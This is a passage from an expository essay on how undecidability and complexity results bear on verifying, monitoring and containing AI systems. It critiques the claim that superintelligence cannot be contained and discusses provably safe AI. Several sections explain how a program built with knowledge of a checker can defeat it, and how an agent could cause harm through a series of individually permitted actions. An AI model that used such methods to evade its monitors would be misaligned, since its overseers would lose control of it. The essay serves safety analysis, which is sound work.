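He draws two practical conclusions. First, in the worst case, an always-correct check done beforehand can't be faster by more than a constant factor than running the program in a sandbox, a closed environment where a monitor blocks forbidden commands. A check that is faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. Second, for finite machines, an always-correct checker for programs with *m* bits of memory takes on the order of 2^*m* steps on some of them, and itself needs nearly *m* bits of memory or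 more.

Pérez-Acle also built the program d for each of eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran d for all *T* steps was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran d for half the limit, after which d waited for the verdict and issued the command two steps later. (His tests on random programs, which no one had designed to defeat a checker, gave a very different picture.)

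As in the halting theorem, each fast checker fails on a program built from that checker. The proof does not produce a single program that is slow for all of them. Anyone who knows that C is always correct can again tell that d is safe without waiting for C.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the same argument for halting within *n* steps, but concludes that nobody can know what a program will do faster than by running it. That is true only of a method that has to be right about every program. We can know what some individual programs will do faster than by running them, such as the loop that keeps adding 2.

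Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in the 1965 paper that founded the study of computational complexity. The theorem states that a sufficiently larger time limit always allows algorithms to decide more problems. For example, some problems have decision procedures that take about *n*³ steps on inputs of length *n* but none that take *n*² steps. Some decidable problems therefore have no fast algorithm that works on every input.

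### Hardness that depends on a conjecture

Most problems that people call hard have no such proof. Gödel noticed the difficulty in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He asked how many steps a machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of length *n*. Trying every text of that length takes exponentially many steps, but he thought that adapting the proof of undecidability would show only that the number of steps grows at least in proportion to *n*. That leaves an enormous gap between the proved minimum and the time needed to try every text.

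Gödel's question became the problem of whether P equals NP. P is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means in time at most some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" instances have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, values that make a logical formula true may be slow to find, but they are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Researchers widely believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

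Even a proof would show only that every fast algorithm fails on some formula. That formula could differ from one algorithm to the next, so the proof would not show that any single formula is hard for all of them. A formula with a million variables is easy if each of its clauses, the conditions that must all hold, includes at least one variable without a "not" in front of it, because setting every variable to "true" satisfies them all.

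*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) relies on several results of this sort, including proofs that checking simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network and EXPSPACE-complete for a certain kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models. An EXPSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest solvable with exponential memory, and a hierarchy theorem for memory proves that no algorithm can solve every instance with much less. The NP-completeness result, by contrast, rules out a fast general method only if P and NP are different.

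Großmann puts these results under the heading that alignment "is not solvable", but says that they are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system or alignment property hard to verify. They therefore count against a general procedure for certifying networks, but don't rule out a developer verifying a particular network they have built, perhaps with easy checking in mind.

### Two hypotheses that turned out to be false

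Conjectures about hardness can be wrong. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two of a network's *n* points, and its textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, researchers adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and used them to argue that many other problems were also hard.

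In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their algorithms take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it.

The refutation used reductions that researchers had originally treated as evidence of hardness. They had translated 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks, and concluded that the triangle problem must be hard too. When Claude found a faster algorithm for a version of the triangle problem, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

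The proved lower bounds for these problems also still hold. For example, 3SUM takes on the order of *n*² steps if an algorithm can learn about the numbers only by testing the signs of certain simple sums of up to three of them. The new algorithms also use other operations, including integer matrix multiplication, so the bound doesn't apply to them. Readers should therefore check which operations a proved bound allows.

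The practical gain is tiny so far. If we ignore constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers, and would halve it only for lists of more than 10^376. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not find a faster algorithm for CNF-SAT, the problem of satisfying logical formulas of the kind described above. The hypothesis that no algorithm for CNF-SAT is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ choices for *n* variables has not been refuted.

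### A lower bound for matrix multiplication

An *n*-by-*n* matrix is a square grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81. Later researchers brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many expect that it could approach 2, since the answer has *n*² entries.

OpenAI proved in October 2026 that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4. Others soon found different proofs. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm, while *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) shows that the ingredients of its own proof, even combined, cannot give a bound below 9/4. This was a limit on one method of proof, and another could still have led to a faster algorithm.

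The result of November 24 ruled out that possibility. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI proved the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof shows that if some algorithm did better, one could use it to repeatedly compress networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows.

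Experts had not expected this result. Gasarch (2026) writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* that he had expected either a further improvement or a long period without one, which would make him suspect that 2.25 was optimal. He had not considered that someone would prove it optimal. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

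The theorem covers algorithms that use only arithmetic on the entries and work for all matrices. Particular pairs of matrices can take fewer operations to multiply. For example, *n* multiplications are enough if both matrices have zeros everywhere except on the main diagonal.

An exponent is also a poor guide to the number of operations needed for matrices of any one size. OpenAI's original argument for the upper bound supplies "no competitive finite matrix size", according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October results. The lower bound does give a figure for each size, at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, but it is weaker than an older bound of roughly 2.5*n*² when *n* is below about 625.

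Another conjecture about hardness became a theorem the same week. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It implies that no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent, which resembles the determinant of a matrix but has no minus signs. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, but P ≠ NP remains a conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the proven lower bounds on circuit size grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, while the best known circuits have a size of about 2ⁿ.

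### What faster computers and better algorithms can change

Suppose computers became a million times faster. A method that takes *n*² steps could then handle inputs a thousand times as long. Checking a network on every possible input could handle only 20 more input bits, because each extra bit doubles the work. The gain would be even smaller for hard statements of Presburger arithmetic, because the lower bound on the number of steps is squared each time the statement grows by 1/*c* symbols. The halting problem would still be undecidable, although programs that halt would do so sooner.

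When the only obstacle is a slow method, a better algorithm can help a great deal, as the parity rule did for the sliding squares. Better algorithms can also overturn a conjectured lower bound, as happened with 3SUM. They can't beat a proved lower bound for the whole class and operations it covers, but they can be fast on a narrower class or use other operations. They also can't make an undecidable problem decidable, though there is always a better sound solver that settles more of its instances.

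A problem with no known algorithm may still be decidable. In 1954 Turing wrote that nobody yet had a systematic method for telling whether two knots are the same. Topologists later found one, building on the work of Wolfgang Haken.

Someone who says that a superintelligence could not verify a particular system because it has too many cases has ruled out only checking them one by one. To rule out every faster method, they would need a lower bound that applies to that system, not just to the class it belongs to. If the bound for the class is only a conjecture, a superintelligence might also refute it.

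## Asking which instances are hard and who chooses them

An undecidability theorem guarantees that every algorithm fails on some instances, but it doesn't show how often those instances turn up. A safety checker might fail on half the programs it receives or on one in a billion. The rate depends on where the programs come from, and it can differ greatly between random programs, programs that people write for a purpose, and programs that someone has designed to defeat the checker.

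### Deciding halting for almost all programs

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that a single fast algorithm settles the halting question for almost all programs of one common kind of Turing machine. A program with *n* states has 2*n* table entries. Each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move, and the next state, which is either one of the *n* states or a separate halt state, so there are (4(*n* + 1))^(2*n*) programs with *n* states. The share of these programs the algorithm settles approaches 100% as *n* grows.

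These machines start at the left-hand end of a blank tape. If a machine tries to move past that end, its head falls off and the computation stops without reaching the halt state, which Hamkins and Miasnikov count as not halting. Their algorithm runs the program until it halts, falls off or repeats a state, which takes at most *n* steps. The algorithm reports the answer if the program halts or falls off, and gives no answer if a state repeats first.

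With a very large number of states, a random program almost certainly enters a new state at each of its first few thousand steps. The instruction for a new state doesn't depend on earlier steps, so the head is equally likely to move left or right, like a walker who tosses a coin before each step. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walker is certain to fall off the end eventually. Half of such walkers fall off at the first step, five-eighths by the third, and 99% within about 6,400 steps.

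The algorithm succeeds because almost all of these programs do nothing interesting. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that almost every program in this model computes a function that gives a result for only finitely many inputs.

The proof fails if the tape extends in both directions, because the head then has no end to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov find this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. For every version of the machine, they can show only that about 13.5% of programs are easy, namely those with no instruction that leads to the halt state. The question for two-way tapes was still open in 2015, according to Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen's *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*.

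### How the programming language changes the answer

Even a minor convention about what counts as a program can change what "most programs" do. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that if we count C++ files with syntax errors as programs that do nothing, then almost every C++ program does nothing.

Calude and Stay describe a similar effect in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*. In a universal language where no program is the beginning of another, the share of *N*-bit strings that are halting programs tends to 0 as *N* grows, which doesn't happen in an ordinary universal language. In the first kind of language, a checker that always answered "runs forever" would be right about almost every long string but wrong about every program that halts.

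We can also make the hard instances of an undecidable problem as rare as we like. For example, it is undecidable whether a number *n* equals 2^*k* for some *k* such that program number *k* halts, because the halting problem reduces to this question. But the answer is "no" for every number that isn't a power of two, and only 20 of the first million numbers are powers of two. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) introduces the term "almost decidable" for undecidable problems that become decidable once we exclude a vanishingly small share of their instances.

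Bienvenu and colleagues looked for results that depend less on such choices by considering *optimal* languages, which waste very little space. For any program in another language, some program in the optimal language prints the same string and is at most a constant number of bits longer. Turing machine tables are not optimal, because renaming the states can give (*n* − 1)! different tables for the same machine.

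In an optimal language, every algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer on at least a fixed share of the programs of up to *n* bits, for all large enough *n*. The share may depend on the algorithm, but it is always above 0. This is also true of algorithms that toss coins.

The proof uses the number of programs that halt, as the counting trick did for 1,000 programs. Suppose an algorithm fails on one in 2^*d* of the programs of up to *n* bits. Counting its "halts" answers gives the number of halting programs to within about 2^(*n*−*d*), so roughly *n* − *d* further bits, plus a few to specify *d*, give the exact number. With the exact number, we can find out which programs halt and what they print, then pick a string that none of them prints. If *d* were large, this procedure would itself be a program of fewer than *n* bits that prints the string, a contradiction. So *d* cannot exceed some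 fixed limit.

Bienvenu and colleagues show that, however small a failure rate we ask for, some algorithm can still achieve it at infinitely many lengths *n*. Whether an algorithm that never gives a wrong answer can do so depends on the optimal language we choose. Anyone who claims that hard programs are rare, or that they are common, therefore has to specify the language and how the programs are picked.

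### Whether a long run is evidence

Calude and Stay assume a probability distribution over running times and use it to calculate how long to wait before the probability that a still-running program will ever halt falls below any chosen level. Every such distribution makes extremely long running times improbable. Their bound is the probability that the assumed distribution gives to times beyond the wait, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

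They support the assumption with an argument about which stopping times are possible. Adding a step counter to a program turns it into a description of the time at which it stops. So if an *N*-bit program is still running after about 2^(2*N*) steps, ignoring a constant factor, it can stop only at a time that has an unusually short description, and few large numbers have one. This limits the times at which the program could stop, but it doesn't show that the program is unlikely to halt, because halting requires only one possible stopping time.

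Calude and Stay also acknowledge how much the waiting time depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-bit program "1" tests the Riemann hypothesis and every other program starts with 0. The waiting time for that test would then be very short, although the test would be no easier. In a more natural language, the program for Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits, so the wait would be more than 10^2,097 steps, and they call such computations hopeless.

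### A test on 2.2 million random programs

Pérez-Acle measured how often a short test goes wrong. He drew 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine that stores whole numbers in a few registers. Programs had to avoid one particular operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not performed the operation by then.

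Only 1.6% of the programs broke the rule. Among violators with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two violators across all program lengths, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. The median violation came between steps two and six, depending on program length, and the slowest came at step 123. Because violators were rare, even the 8-step test wrongly approved fewer than 0.6% of the programs with 24 instructions.

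To score the tests, Pérez-Acle needed to know which programs were violators. He could determine this if, for example, a program halted, returned to an earlier configuration or contained no forbidden instruction. He left programs he could not classify out of the error rates. These could include any program that breaks the rule only after an enormous number of steps, so the perfect score at 128 steps applies only to programs whose behaviour he could determine.

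The 8-step test also missed more violators as programs grew longer, starting from none at four instructions. Pérez-Acle proves that no fixed number of steps is enough for programs of every length.

For a different rule, longer tests eliminated wrong approvals but not wrong rejections. This rule required a program to publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it received. Tests of 128 steps or more again missed no known violators. But at every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length, and this share did not fall as the limit rose. Pérez-Acle examined the rejections at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that in every case the program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

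Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". He warns that his sample gives every sequence of instructions the same chance of being drawn, and that drawing programs another way would give different rates. He does not estimate how deployed AI agents behave or how often anyone writes a program to defeat a checker.

### Programs with a purpose and famous open questions

A short test that works on random programs can fail on programs that people write. A payroll program may run for months before it makes an annual payment, and a 128-step test would not reach that payment. One of Pérez-Acle's own examples searches for a square of at least one million and performs the forbidden operation when it finds one, at step 1,001. The 128-step test, which missed no known violator among the random programs, would have approved it. But programmers also try to write code that they and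 their colleagues can follow, which can make a program much easier to check from its text than a random one of the same length.

The examples in discussions of undecidability are also unrepresentative because they are unusually hard. Goldbach's conjecture and Antihydra are well known because mathematicians have tried and failed to settle them, while many easier questions of the same form never attracted attention. Of the 181,385,789 five-state machines that needed classifying, only 13, or about one in 14 million, required a proof of their own. Someone who had read only about those 13 would greatly overestimate how hard five-state machines usually are to classify.

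### When the program's author knows the checker

The worst case matters when whoever or whatever produces a program can take the checker into account. The diagonal argument then shows how to defeat the checker, because the program can run a copy of the checker on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. A low error rate on random programs doesn't prevent this, since a single program on which the checker fails is enough.

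The recipe works only if the author knows the checker, or has something that gives the same answers, and the checker doesn't change after the author finishes the program. The program also needs enough running time to consult its copy of the checker. The author gains little against a sound checker that may withhold approval, because a gatekeeper who runs only approved programs just loses the use of a harmless one.

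Selection can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. About a thousand of Pérez-Acle's 200,000 programs with 24 instructions broke the rule but passed the 8-step test. Suppose people kept only the programs that passed, then ranked them by a performance measure that happened to favour the forbidden operation. Nearly all the top programs could then be violators, even though the test wrongly approved less than 0.6% of the original programs. Selection can also make checking easier, for instance if a gatekeeper accepts only programs that come with proofs.

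### Why an undecidable problem does not give a secure cipher

Cryptographers want problems that are hard for everyone except the holder of a secret. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, considers using undecidable problems because AI may discover new attacks on the problems that ciphers now rely on. No future algorithm could solve an undecidable problem in general, but Zhang acknowledges that this does not make the instances in a cipher secure.

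A cipher needs a quick way to produce instances together with their secret answers, and those instances must be hard for anyone without the secret. The halting theorem doesn't provide this, because it doesn't identify any one program that is hard for every attacker. A program whose behaviour nobody knows would also be useless to the person who has to decrypt the message.

RSA, a widely used cipher, relies on a decidable problem, factoring large numbers. Anyone can multiply two large random primes and know the factors of the product, which other people would have to find. No one has proved that factoring is hard, but by late November 2026 no laboratory had publicly broken RSA at the usual key length of 2,048 bits.

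Wagner and Magyarik (1985), in *A Public-Key Cryptosystem Based on the Word Problem*, proposed a cipher based on an undecidable problem. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message using published information, but only the owner of a private key should be able to decrypt it. Earlier ciphers based on NP-complete problems had failed, and Wagner and Magyarik thought that cryptographers had come to depend too much on factoring.

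The word problem resembles Turing's substitution puzzles. A word is a row of letters, and each letter has an inverse that cancels it when they are side by side. A player may insert or delete these canceling pairs, or any word from a fixed list of words called relators. The problem is to decide whether the player can turn a given word into the empty word. For some lists of relators, no algorithm can decide this for every word.

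In a very small version of the cipher, the letters are a and b, their inverses are A and B, and the only relator is abAB. The owner publishes these rules and two words, a for the message 0 and b for the message 1. To send 0, someone starts with a and makes random insertions and deletions, perhaps ending with aabAB. The private key is an extra relator, here b, that makes the problem easy. Deleting every b and B leaves aaA, which cancels to a, so the message is 0. If the sender had started with b and reached abA, the same deletions would leave aA, which cancels to nothing, so the message would be 1. These rules are far too simple to hide anything, and the real proposal used many more letters and relators.

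An eavesdropper knows that the intercepted word came from one of the two published words, so she can apply the rules to both in every possible way until the intercepted word appears. Wagner and Magyarik credit Gilles Brassard with this observation and accept that "in no sense is cryptanalysis undecidable". The equivalence of two words is semi-decidable, and the eavesdropper only has to confirm a "yes".

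Birget, Magliveras and Sramka (2005) point out in *On public-key cryptosystems based on combinatorial group theory* that the cipher therefore depends on a different and generally easier problem. Shpilrain (2018) writes in *Problems in group theory motivated by cryptography* that the undecidability of the word problem "has no bearing" on the cipher's security.

Wagner and Magyarik hoped that the eavesdropper's search would take too long. Morar and Ushakov (2014) proved in *Search problems in groups and branching processes* that if the sender inserts relators at random positions, a polynomial-time algorithm can decipher most of the resulting words. This is true for any finite list of letters and relators, even one whose word problem is undecidable. The exponent in their bound grows with the length of the relators, so the attack could still be slow in practice. But an attacker may not need it,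 because Gonzalez Vasco and Steinwandt (2002) showed in *Reaction Attacks on Public Key Cryptosystems Based on the Word Problem* how to recover the private key just by watching what a legitimate recipient does.

The eavesdropper can use a similar search against any public-key cipher whose owner always decrypts correctly. She encrypts each possible message with each possible set of random choices until she obtains the intercepted text. No other message could have produced that text, because the owner would then sometimes decrypt it wrongly. So she can always break such a cipher in principle, and its security depends entirely on how long that takes.

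Shpilrain describes a cipher that avoids this attack by letting the owner occasionally make mistakes. The owner publishes two lists of relators and keeps secret which one makes every word equivalent to the empty word. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power who only repeats the sender's encryption reads each bit correctly with probability 3/4. Shpilrain sets aside attacks on the owner's key, but one of these also succeeds with unlimited computing power and, like the earlier attack, only requires confirming a "yes". The eavesdropper searches both lists for a proof that every letter is equivalent to the empty word. Only one search will succeed, which tells her which list is which, and she can then decrypt at least as well as the owner.

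Zhang's own example cipher also relies on a decidable problem. Alice and Bob share a random string *s* of *n* bits. Alice publishes the values of certain quadratic formulas at *s*, together with a random selection of positions in the string. To send a one-bit message, she adds up the bits of *s* at those positions and flips the message if the sum is odd. An eavesdropper could try all 2ⁿ strings, so Zhang has to assume that no fast method recovers *s* from the published values, and states that this assumption does not follow from undecidability. Alice and Bob don't need the assumption here, because they already share a secret. Alice could hide the message perfectly by using a single bit of *s* to decide whether to flip it and publishing nothing about *s*.

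Zhang also mentions a more promising connection, which Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020. Much of cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on most inputs. Liu and Pass showed that these functions exist exactly when a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute on average, in a precise sense. The time limit makes this version computable, so the result depends on how hard typical instances are and not on undecidability.

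## Testing the claim that no one can verify or contain a superintelligent system

The best-known argument that undecidability makes superintelligence uncontrollable began as a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which argued that limits on what any computer can work out prevent people from reliably keeping such a system from doing harm. The revised version (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and attracted wide press coverage. It describes a superintelligence held in perfect isolation while experts test it and decide whether to let it out. Whether the experts could verify that it is harmless is a question about one system.

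### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to the result. The *harming problem* is to decide, for every R and D, whether running R on D will harm humans. A function called Control should allow the run if it is harmless and block it otherwise.

Their proof uses this program, where T is any Turing machine and I is any input to it:

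```
program HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

T has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm for the harming problem would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. This result, the paper's Theorem 1, uses the same reduction as the earlier proof about programs that issue a forbidden command, and it is correct as long as "harm" has an exact meaning.

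They state in Corollary 3 that the containment problem is incomputable. They correctly explain that this means no single algorithm can solve every instance of the problem, but the paper's title makes a different claim.

### From every program to one superintelligence

Assumption 2 is supposed to connect the theorem to superintelligence. Under this assumption, R can simulate any Turing machine, D includes every input such a machine could receive, and R's programming language has an operation that harms humans. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that nobody can compute whether a superintelligent machine will do harm.

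This doesn't follow, because a system that can simulate every program doesn't have to act on what those programs do. For example, an interpreter could accept T and I, run T on I, and print the result without ever using the harmful operation. It would meet every condition in Assumption 2, but anyone could see from its text that it never causes harm.

The proof comes close to a better argument. HaltHarm is one fixed program, and only T and I vary. There can therefore be infinitely many questions about a single system, one for each input, and that class of questions can be undecidable. Applying this argument to a particular superintelligence would require showing how to compute, for every T and I, an input that makes the system do harm exactly when T halts on I.

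But such a system is unsafe, since it does harm whenever T is a machine that stops at once. More generally, the question of which inputs make a given system do harm can be undecidable only if infinitely many inputs do and infinitely many don't. Otherwise a finite table of exceptions would answer it. If a system is safe on every input, a program that always answers "harmless" decides the harming problem for it. So this kind of undecidability affects people who want to use a system that is sometimes dangerous and sort its inputs in advance.

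### Predicting harm and preventing it

A monitor can contain HaltHarm without predicting whether T will halt. Harm is an explicit operation in this model, so the monitor can run the program and stop it just before that operation. This prevents all harm from any program in the model and never interrupts a harmless run. The monitor fails the definition of Control only because Control has to return its answer before the run begins.

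Großmann cites the theorem as a limit on monitoring, writing that no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. This is true if the action is starting an arbitrary program, but not if it is a single command that the monitor can recognize.

A container could also block every run that a sound checker cannot prove harmless. At the extreme, it would block everything. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this option and object that it would forgo the system's benefits. Their theorem therefore rules out a container that decides in advance and never errs in either direction. They changed "such containment" in the 2016 abstract to "total containment" in 2021, which is closer to what they had proved, and kept the same proof. They also write that people will at best face a small but positive error rate. A checker that may withhold approval can avoid approving anything harmful, although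 it will block some harmless runs.

They acknowledge that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does, works for some programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that it could help with superintelligence, because such a system would be written in a Turing-complete language and would take the state of the world as its input. The interpreter that only prints is also written in a Turing-complete language and accepts unlimited inputs, yet it is easy to verify. Engineers have also proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, which is written mostly in C, a Turing-complete language.

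The discussion at the end of the 2021 version is more cautious than the title. Nobody can prove that launching a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but people are confident that it won't. The authors write that computability theory cannot answer whether people could be as confident about a superintelligence.

Their illustration of how hard containment would be is also out of date. They pointed to about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had yet proved would run forever, but the busy beaver collaboration has since settled every five-state machine. The 2021 version adds that undecidability doesn't stop anyone from settling the busy beaver question for a given number of states. It only means that the algorithm must become more complex as that number grows. The same reasoning applies to a given superintelligence.

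### The reply from Cambridge

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published in February 2021 by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, argues that the mistake is to apply a result about arbitrary programs to particular ones. Engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easier to verify. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

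The reply also addresses Assumption 2, arguing that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER answers that such a person could carry out any program but chooses what to calculate for a reason, so nobody would call people unpredictable in principle on these grounds.

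CSER slightly overstates its case when it writes that creating a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Nobody has shown that any program is unpredictable in that sense. A program whose outcome nobody can predict *at present* takes only a few lines, such as one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. CSER does accept that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and describes their unintended consequences as a great potential source of risk.

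### Agents that run other people's programs

A defender of the original argument can answer that useful AI systems do run arbitrary programs, because their users ask them to. A coding agent receives a program, runs it and acts on the result.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a guarantee about a language model can break when the model is used in an agent. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps if it hasn't finished. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, gives it tools and may let it run code it has written itself. A guarantee about each of the model's answers doesn't automatically cover the loop, which may never end. Some reasoning systems also append "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, so that it continues.

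The improved argument applies to an agent like this. If users can get it to take a harmful action when a program of their choice halts, no algorithm can sort all their requests into harmful and harmless. Even when filtering requests is decidable, it can take too much computation. Großmann cites a proof that, for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

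Designers can still restrict what the agent does with its results. Suppose it runs programs in a sandbox where a monitor blocks every network connection. The agent can run any program, and the guarantee that it never connects to the network depends on the monitor, which is much simpler than the agent. Similarly, the interpreter described earlier stops a program just before any forbidden command. Programs run through this interpreter form a checkable class that includes an equivalent of every safe program.

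This becomes much harder if the agent may send emails, spend money or write software for other people to run. It could do harm through a series of individually permitted actions, so its designers would have to specify which combinations to block. Nobody has shown whether any checkable class contains agents that are this general and also safe in the sense people care about, and the undecidability of the harming problem doesn't settle the question.

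### Making the output acceptable

Melo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but they treat this as a reason to build alignment in from the start. They assume a *judge function*, an algorithm that takes an input and the model's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Developers begin with a finite set of models and operations proved to satisfy the judge function. Every finite combination of these is also aligned, so there are infinitely many provably aligned models.

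A simple example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Training doesn't guarantee an output between 0 and 1, but adding a final step that changes negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1 does. Melo and colleagues generalize this to a filter that runs the model and submits its output to the judge. If the judge rejects the output, the filter returns one that the judge is known to approve. This works for any model that always halts. Users don't need to know whether the original model was aligned, and the filter doesn't reveal it.

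The published title claims more than this. Halting alone does not make alignment decidable. The program T in the earlier discussion of Rice's theorem always halts, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when a given machine never halts. If the judge approves only the output 0, no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it is aligned. Checking every input also requires a finite number of inputs. The filter avoids the problem because it handles one input at a time.

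Melo and colleagues also propose a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any possible reward, and they write that this guarantees halting. The guarantee holds only if the system maximizes that function, and whether it does is an alignment question. A step counter that cuts the system off doesn't depend on that assumption.

They conclude that there are many AIs that nobody can prove to be aligned or misaligned. For a model that always halts, a single output that the judge rejects would prove it misaligned. So if such a model can't be proved aligned or misaligned, it is aligned.

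### How advocates of provable safety answer Rice's theorem

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose extending proof-carrying code to every powerful AI system. Chips and operating systems would refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a machine-checked proof that it meets a set of safety requirements. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof doesn't require trusting whoever found it. Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect that for most of these programs, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code.

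Rice's theorem doesn't block this plan, because nobody has to classify arbitrary programs. A program without a safety proof doesn't run, even if it is safe. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains that compiler designers respond to the theorem in a similar way, by restricting the structure of programs so that specific properties become decidable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists related research, including systems built from small verified components and methods for turning what a network has learned into verified code.

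The checking half of the plan already works on a large scale. Volunteers in the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by machine, without trusting Claude, which had helped him find it. But they could check the proof against an exact statement of the hypothesis, and someone has to supply an exact statement of what to prove about an AI system.

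*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) says that a safety guarantee needs three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. This objection also applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". A proof shows only that something is impossible under its assumptions about the hardware and the world, and some of those could be wrong.

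### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite hardware

Gumbau Mezquita argues that Melo and colleagues cannot escape undecidability by restricting AI to finite machines that halt. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of towns and the roads that join them. Logicians describe structures in first-order logic, whose sentences can refer to all objects or to some object, as in "every town has a road to another town." Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

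The proof translates halting into logic, using a sentence that describes a complete run of a given Turing machine M. The objects stand for moments in time and positions on the tape, and the relations record M's state, the position of its head and the symbols on the tape. The sentence requires the run to start correctly, follow M's table at every step and end with M halting. Some finite structure satisfies the sentence exactly when M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually identify every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

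Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can certify any one fixed finite system, but argues that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem only rules out a procedure that decides every sentence, and the safety of one program on all finite hardware is a single sentence. For example, the parity argument about the loop that keeps adding 2 is a short proof that covers infinitely many finite machines. It works however many bits the computer uses to store *x*, because wrapping round always subtracts an even number.

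He adds that checking even a fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This too is a result about a class of questions. His example is chess, but the hardness results concern chess generalized to boards of every size, and the ordinary eight-by-eight board is a single case.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

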